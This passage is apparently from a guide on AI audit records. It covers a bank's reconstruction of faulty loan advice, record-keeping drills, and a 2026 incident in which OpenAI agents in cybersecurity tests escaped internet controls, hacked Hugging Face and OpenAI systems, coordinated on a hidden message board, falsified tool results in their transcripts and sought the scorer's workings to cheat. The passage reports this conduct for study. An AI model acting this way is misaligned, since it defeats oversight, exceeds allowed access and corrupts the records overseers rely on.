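Without the snapshot, the bank could still show that the model received version 7, that version 8 was in force, and that the advice broke version 8's limit. But it could not test whether the same model would have answered differently if given version 8, and a newer model would be a poor substitute in that test.

The bank's other records from March would be more useful. The bank rebuilt its index on 9 March while still using the same model snapshot. Suppose that between 1 March and the rebuild, 36 customers asked about loans with repayments of 28% to 35% of their income, and the assistant called the loan suitable for 33 of them. In the weeks after the rebuild, it did so for 4 of 41 similar customers. This comparison is less convincing than the controlled test because the two groups may have differed in other ways, but it uses replies that the model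 actually gave in March.

The bank should do this search even if the snapshot is available, because it identifies 32 other customers who received the same bad advice.

### The bank's written account

The bank's account should separate records from interpretation, as LEDGER does for agents' sessions. Kim and colleagues also designed LEDGER to mark transcript entries it can't recognise, so that they don't silently disappear. For the same reason, the bank should list what it doesn't know.

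| Statement | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| At 14:12 on 3 March, the assistant told the customer that the loan suited her | Recorded | The displayed text, which matches her screenshot |
| The model received version 7 of the policy when version 8 was in force | Recorded | The prompt, the search record and the policy archive |
| The repayment was above the limit in force | Calculated from recorded figures | 31% of her income, against a limit of 28% |
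| The old policy probably led to the recommendation | Inferred | 46 of 50 runs with version 7, against 5 of 50 with version 8 |
| Whether this reply would have been different with version 8 | Unknown | The model sometimes recommended the loan with either version |
| What the model's full reasoning contained | Unknown | The provider returned only a summary |
| Whether the provider changed its default settings after March | Unknown | The bank did not set them, and the provider has not answered |

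The bank upholds the complaint and writes to the customer: "On 3 March our assistant told you that this loan suited you. It used an affordability policy that we had replaced two days earlier. Under the policy in force that day, the repayments were too high for your income. Our tests suggest that the old policy was the most likely reason for the advice, though we cannot be certain."

The index logs show that the policy was out of date because the bank rebuilt the index on a fixed schedule, and publishing a new policy did not update it. The bank now rebuilds the index whenever a policy changes, and the application rejects passages from withdrawn versions, so the bank does not need to change the model.

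### What the Hugging Face investigators could establish

Investigators of a real incident in 2026 had far more reasoning text than the bank, but they still did not fully establish motive. In July, OpenAI models in cybersecurity tests got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

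OpenAI's technical report describes how OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their records. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own security incident, and had also found the address of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

The outside evidence comes mainly from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two people from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1.2 million entries from an unauthorised message board, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions with the raw reasoning. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers.

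OpenAI searched its transcripts for the board's location and found about 1,200 agents that had used it. The investigators then used a language model to classify the transcripts, and the results indicated that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway. A search of the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human and none that did.

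The investigators could not have been this confident with the first transcripts they received. OpenAI had chosen those roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and later estimated that they covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied transcripts for the agents that a simple search linked to the board. To test the larger set, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for six more, and concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

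In at least 96 transcripts from the larger set, about 7%, agents had made the transcript show something other than what really happened when they used a tool. Every case METR found was a small test and easy to spot, but METR can't rule out subtler ones. A hash chain would not catch this, because the entries were already false when the software saved them.

### Where the accounts of motive differ

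The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit known software flaws, and some of its tasks may be impossible. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Those 198 tasks, 22% of the test, made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. This is good evidence that blocked tasks contributed to the behaviour, and it does not depend on the agents' own explanations. But hard tasks also kept agents working longer, which gave them more time to find the board.

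The reasoning traces help explain why agents kept looking for ways to cheat after working out how to produce the answers the test required, which would be puzzling from their actions alone. Their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer, the software that marks the test, to read their transcripts and reject answers they had obtained improperly, although OpenAI's scorer made no such check.

METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. It had a language model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents and solutions or transcripts for about 30%.

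OpenAI's report instead describes agents that tried to cheat by finding solutions online. Fortune (2026), drawing on Hugging Face's own findings in July, also reported that the models were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. The accounts differ partly in emphasis, because most agents in METR's sample showed both interests. More published evidence supports METR's conclusion, but its staff did not have time to check the classifications carefully. The reasoning traces may also omit motives.

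The reports also differ on tampering. OpenAI says it observed attempts to manipulate tool records, but none affected the logs its graders and monitors use. METR found altered tool results in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. Both statements can be true only if the graders and monitors use different records from those transcripts, and outsiders can't check whether they do.

### What the investigators lacked

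The transcripts did not include a time for each action. The investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent had looked up the time, for example by running a command that displays it. When they hid known times and tried to predict them, the median error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. The estimates are therefore good enough for a general timeline but could put two actions in the wrong order.

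OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a week after the period under investigation. By then, agents had gained permissions that could have let them alter old messages. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents did so, but can't rule it out without an earlier copy.

The investigators also could not run the main model, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. A bank faces the same problem when its provider retires a model snapshot. In its own preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that using the software and system prompt from its public products could make models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test. OpenAI changed the software and the prompt together, so this result does not show how much each contributed.

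Most transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. It missed a large amount of data while preparing one early chart. It also often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR saw no specific sign that the model lied but was not confident of detecting a lie.

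Some questions were outside the scope of the investigators' work. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. METR gives a formal start date of 26 June but says it saw almost nothing from before 7 July. The investigators did not study how training produced the behaviour, but OpenAI did, and found that cheating became more common during the relevant training runs. In one case, an agent received a reward after copying the reference answer.

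According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to examine root causes too, and accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI could remove confidential material from METR's report, but METR says it has noted every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. It also acknowledges that it made some decisions about the text partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in.

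### Testing the record with a drill

The bank can test its records before a complaint arrives by choosing past outputs at random and asking staff who did not build the system to reconstruct them. For each output, the staff should answer the first eight of the bank's ten questions, which range from what snapshot ran to who approved the configuration. They should have a fixed time, such as one working day, and no help from the engineers.

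The bank must choose the outputs from an independent list, such as the gateway's request log, because a sample drawn from the record store would never include a call that the store had missed. The sample should cover the whole retention period, because a record from last week may be readable when one from nine months ago is not.

If staff reconstruct 59 out of 59 outputs, the bank can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 5%. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of 59 successes in a row would be:

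`0.95^59 = 0.048`

A smaller drill with 20 successes out of 20 would show only that the failure rate is probably below 14%. To allow one failure and still meet the same standard as 59 out of 59, the bank would need a sample of 93. It should choose the sample size before it starts, because staff who kept adding cases until the result looked good would overstate their confidence.

Staff can also reconstruct an output incorrectly without noticing. To catch this, another team can make a few test calls each month, keep its own notes of the prompts and replies, and include those calls in a later drill. The team can also alter a copy of a record to see whether the integrity check detects the change.

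| Failure | How it shows in a drill |
|---|---|
| The bank kept a hash but not the text | The hash leads to an empty entry in the store |
| Software destroyed an encryption key too early | The record exists, but nobody can read it |
| The application changed the prompt after logging it | The provider's token count does not fit the saved text |
| The provider returned only the alias | The requested and returned model names are identical and undated |
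| The document store keeps only the latest policy | The policy's hash does not match the one in the search record |
| An agent handoff created a new trace identifier | A tool result or instruction has no earlier step |
| A software update renamed a field | Searches find nothing from before a certain date |
| Staff confuse local time with the log's time zone | They find no call at the stated time, or find someone else's |
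| Staff use today's rate or policy | Their account cites a document newer than the call |
| The records make sense only to the people who built the system | Staff have to ask an engineer what a field means |
| Nobody can approve access to the restricted store | The time runs out before anyone opens the prompt |
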